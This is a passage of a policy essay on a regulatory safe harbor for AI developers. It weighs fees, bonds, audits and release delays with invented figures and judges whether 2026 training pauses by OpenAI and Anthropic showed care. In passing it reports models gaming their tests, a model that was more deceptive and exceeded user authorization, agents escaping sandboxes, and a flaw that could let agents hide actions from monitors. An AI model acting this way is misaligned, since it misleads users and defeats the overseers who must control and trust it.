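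An application fee is a sunk cost that careful and careless developers pay equally. In the invented example, a flat fee of 8 would drive out the careful developer, which gains 7 from joining, and still leave an unchecked pretender with 10. Paperwork is even worse, because a pretender can make up information that a careful developer has to look up. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a 2023 paper on signals of good intentions, calls this problem "fakeability", meaning how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal stands for.

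Both costs are also hard on small companies. If a careful developer a tenth of the size gets a tenth of the benefits, it gains 1.2 from joining. If it has to do the same paperwork as everyone else, at a cost of 5, joining would leave it 3.8 worse off, so it stays out, however good its safety work is.

A bond that members forfeit if they conceal evidence is better. Suppose each member deposits 20, and the regulator catches half of the pretenders and wrongly accuses 5% of careful members. The bond costs a careful developer 1 on average and a pretender 10. It works like a fine, except that the regulator already holds the money, so a start-up can't avoid paying by going bankrupt. But if the regulator catches only 10% of pretenders, the bond costs a pretender 2 on average. A careful start-up may also struggle to raise the deposit, which is a reason to make it smaller for smaller companies.

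When members give auditors open access, each visit takes up staff time at every company. A careful developer mostly loses that time and some secrecy, but a careless developer posing as a careful one could also be caught at each visit.

A correction deadline applies only to hazards that somebody has found, so it can burden careful developers more than careless ones, even though the careless developers' models have more hazards. In the earlier example, the careful developer found 4 of its 5 hazards and the careless one found 1 of its 10, so the careful one would have more to fix. If outside testers found 80% of the hazards in each model, the careful developer would have to fix 4 and the careless one 8. Deadlines therefore need to be combined with independent testing.

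Delaying a release can be very expensive. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that developers recoup a significant share of a leading model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. A fixed delay, such as 30 days for everyone, would hurt whichever company had the most valuable model, careful or not. A delay that lasts until the developer has fixed its serious hazards is harder on careless developers. If each week of delay costs one unit, a careful developer that needs two weeks loses 2, and a careless one that needs twelve loses 12. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly argued that slowing AI development means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

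A regulator might misjudge any of these costs. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies and governments may think differently about the costs of a signal. A month's delay might seem trivial to an official but disastrous to a company whose rival is about to release a better model.

### Were the pauses of 2026 evidence of care?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 at their own expense. If a careless developer wouldn't have done this, a regulator could treat the slowdowns as a signal of care.

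On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its own framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, as Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reported, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

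OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to research. The company also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said the computing for the Hugging Face investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's annualized revenue was then more than $40 billion, or about $110 million a day. The lost research time may have cost OpenAI much more than the computing, but outsiders can't tell.

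Anthropic's public statements gave a poor idea of what it was doing. Four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. On 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the July incidents and had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Some of these pauses had probably begun before OpenAI announced its own. A regulator that relied on announcements would have thought in mid-August that only OpenAI had paused anything.

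A careless developer would also have had strong reasons to pause after the Hugging Face attack. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as apparently competing to look attentive to safety. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was legitimate but also told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

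Suppose that after such an incident 90% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones would pause. A regulator that thought a developer had a 50% chance of being careful should raise its estimate only to 53% after seeing it pause. If 30% of careful developers and 3% of careless ones would take a similar step before any incident, seeing that step should raise the regulator's estimate from 50% to 91%.

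Anthropic did take some costly steps before July. In February it discarded three days of training after noticing that a model was learning to game its tests. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features.

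These steps are better evidence of care than the pauses in August, because no public scandal forced them. But the evidence comes from Anthropic's own account, published after its incidents, and the company chose what to include. It also had commercial reasons to repair its training, since customers don't want a model that cheats. Anthropic admitted that the work had not covered outside evaluations, where the July incidents occurred.

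OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, is harder to judge. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI found in its own tests that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorized. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. A careless developer might not have run the tests, or might have released the model anyway.

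But OpenAI didn't give up the whole model. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and plans to keep refining the shelved model for later versions, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports. It could also have lost customers by releasing an agent that misreports its own actions, especially after that summer's break-ins. The decision is fairly good evidence that OpenAI took these test results seriously, but weaker evidence about how it treats hazards that customers wouldn't notice.

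By then OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models a second time, after an agent got limited access to the internet. This pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

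The length of a pause therefore doesn't show whether a developer used the time well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. A safe harbor could credit precautions that a member registered with the regulator before an incident and that auditors then checked. It should give little or no credit for a pause that began after the public learned of the incident.

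### A specimen safe harbor

The terms below put these choices together. The time limits are illustrative.

| Term | Strongest objection |
|---|---|
| Nobody may use a member's hazard report against it, and regulators reduce fines for hazards it reports promptly. Victims can still sue, using other evidence. | Developers fear a mass-casualty lawsuit most, and this does little to protect them from one. They may not bother to join. |
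| A member never loses protection for reporting a hazard. It does for concealing one, knowingly making a false statement, or missing a correction deadline without good reason. | A company could build one dangerous model after another and remain a member by reporting each of them. |
| A member restricts access to a dangerous capability within 7 days and repairs it within 60, or agrees on a longer plan with the regulator. It releases no new model until it has fixed the serious hazards that outside testers found. | Rivals outside the program, including foreign ones, can release less safe models in the meantime and take its customers. |
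| The regulator assigns the auditors, who may arrive unannounced. | Everyone with access to a developer's systems is another person who could leak its secrets or help someone steal its models. |
| Each member posts a bond in proportion to its revenue and forfeits it for proven concealment. | Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A small company with a very dangerous model would have little to lose. |
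| A panel with no part in recruiting members decides on expulsion. A court hears appeals, and the member keeps its bond until it loses. | A rich developer could prolong its appeal until the model in question was obsolete. |
| Expulsion cancels fine reductions back to the first concealment. Reports that the member made honestly stay protected. | A company that deceived the regulator keeps part of its protection, and its victims can't use some of the clearest evidence. |
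| Membership lapses after two years unless the regulator reviews and renews it. | A backlog of reviews could cost careful members their protection through no fault of their own. |

The objection about dangerous companies that keep reporting is partly right. These terms would keep such a company's hazards visible, but stopping it from building dangerous models would require ordinary regulation that applied to members and non-members alike. That regulation would also help with domestic rivals that stay outside the program, but not with foreign ones.

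The doubt about whether anyone would join is more serious. Suppose the narrow legal protection is worth nothing to a careful developer, while a better reputation and lighter oversight are together worth 10. A 5% chance of wrongful expulsion reduces that to 9.5. Taking part costs 5, the bond costs 1 on average, and a two-week delay costs 2, which leaves a gain of 1.5. If the benefits were worth 8 instead of 10, the developer would lose 0.4 by joining and would stay out.

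In the invented example, a pretender would lose 7 million under these terms if the regulator caught half of all pretenders, even before counting any delay to its releases. If the regulator caught only one in ten, a pretender would gain 5 million unless outside testers delayed its models. If too few careful developers joined, a legislature could offer broader protection from lawsuits, but in this example each extra million that this saved a careful developer would save an undetected pretender five million.
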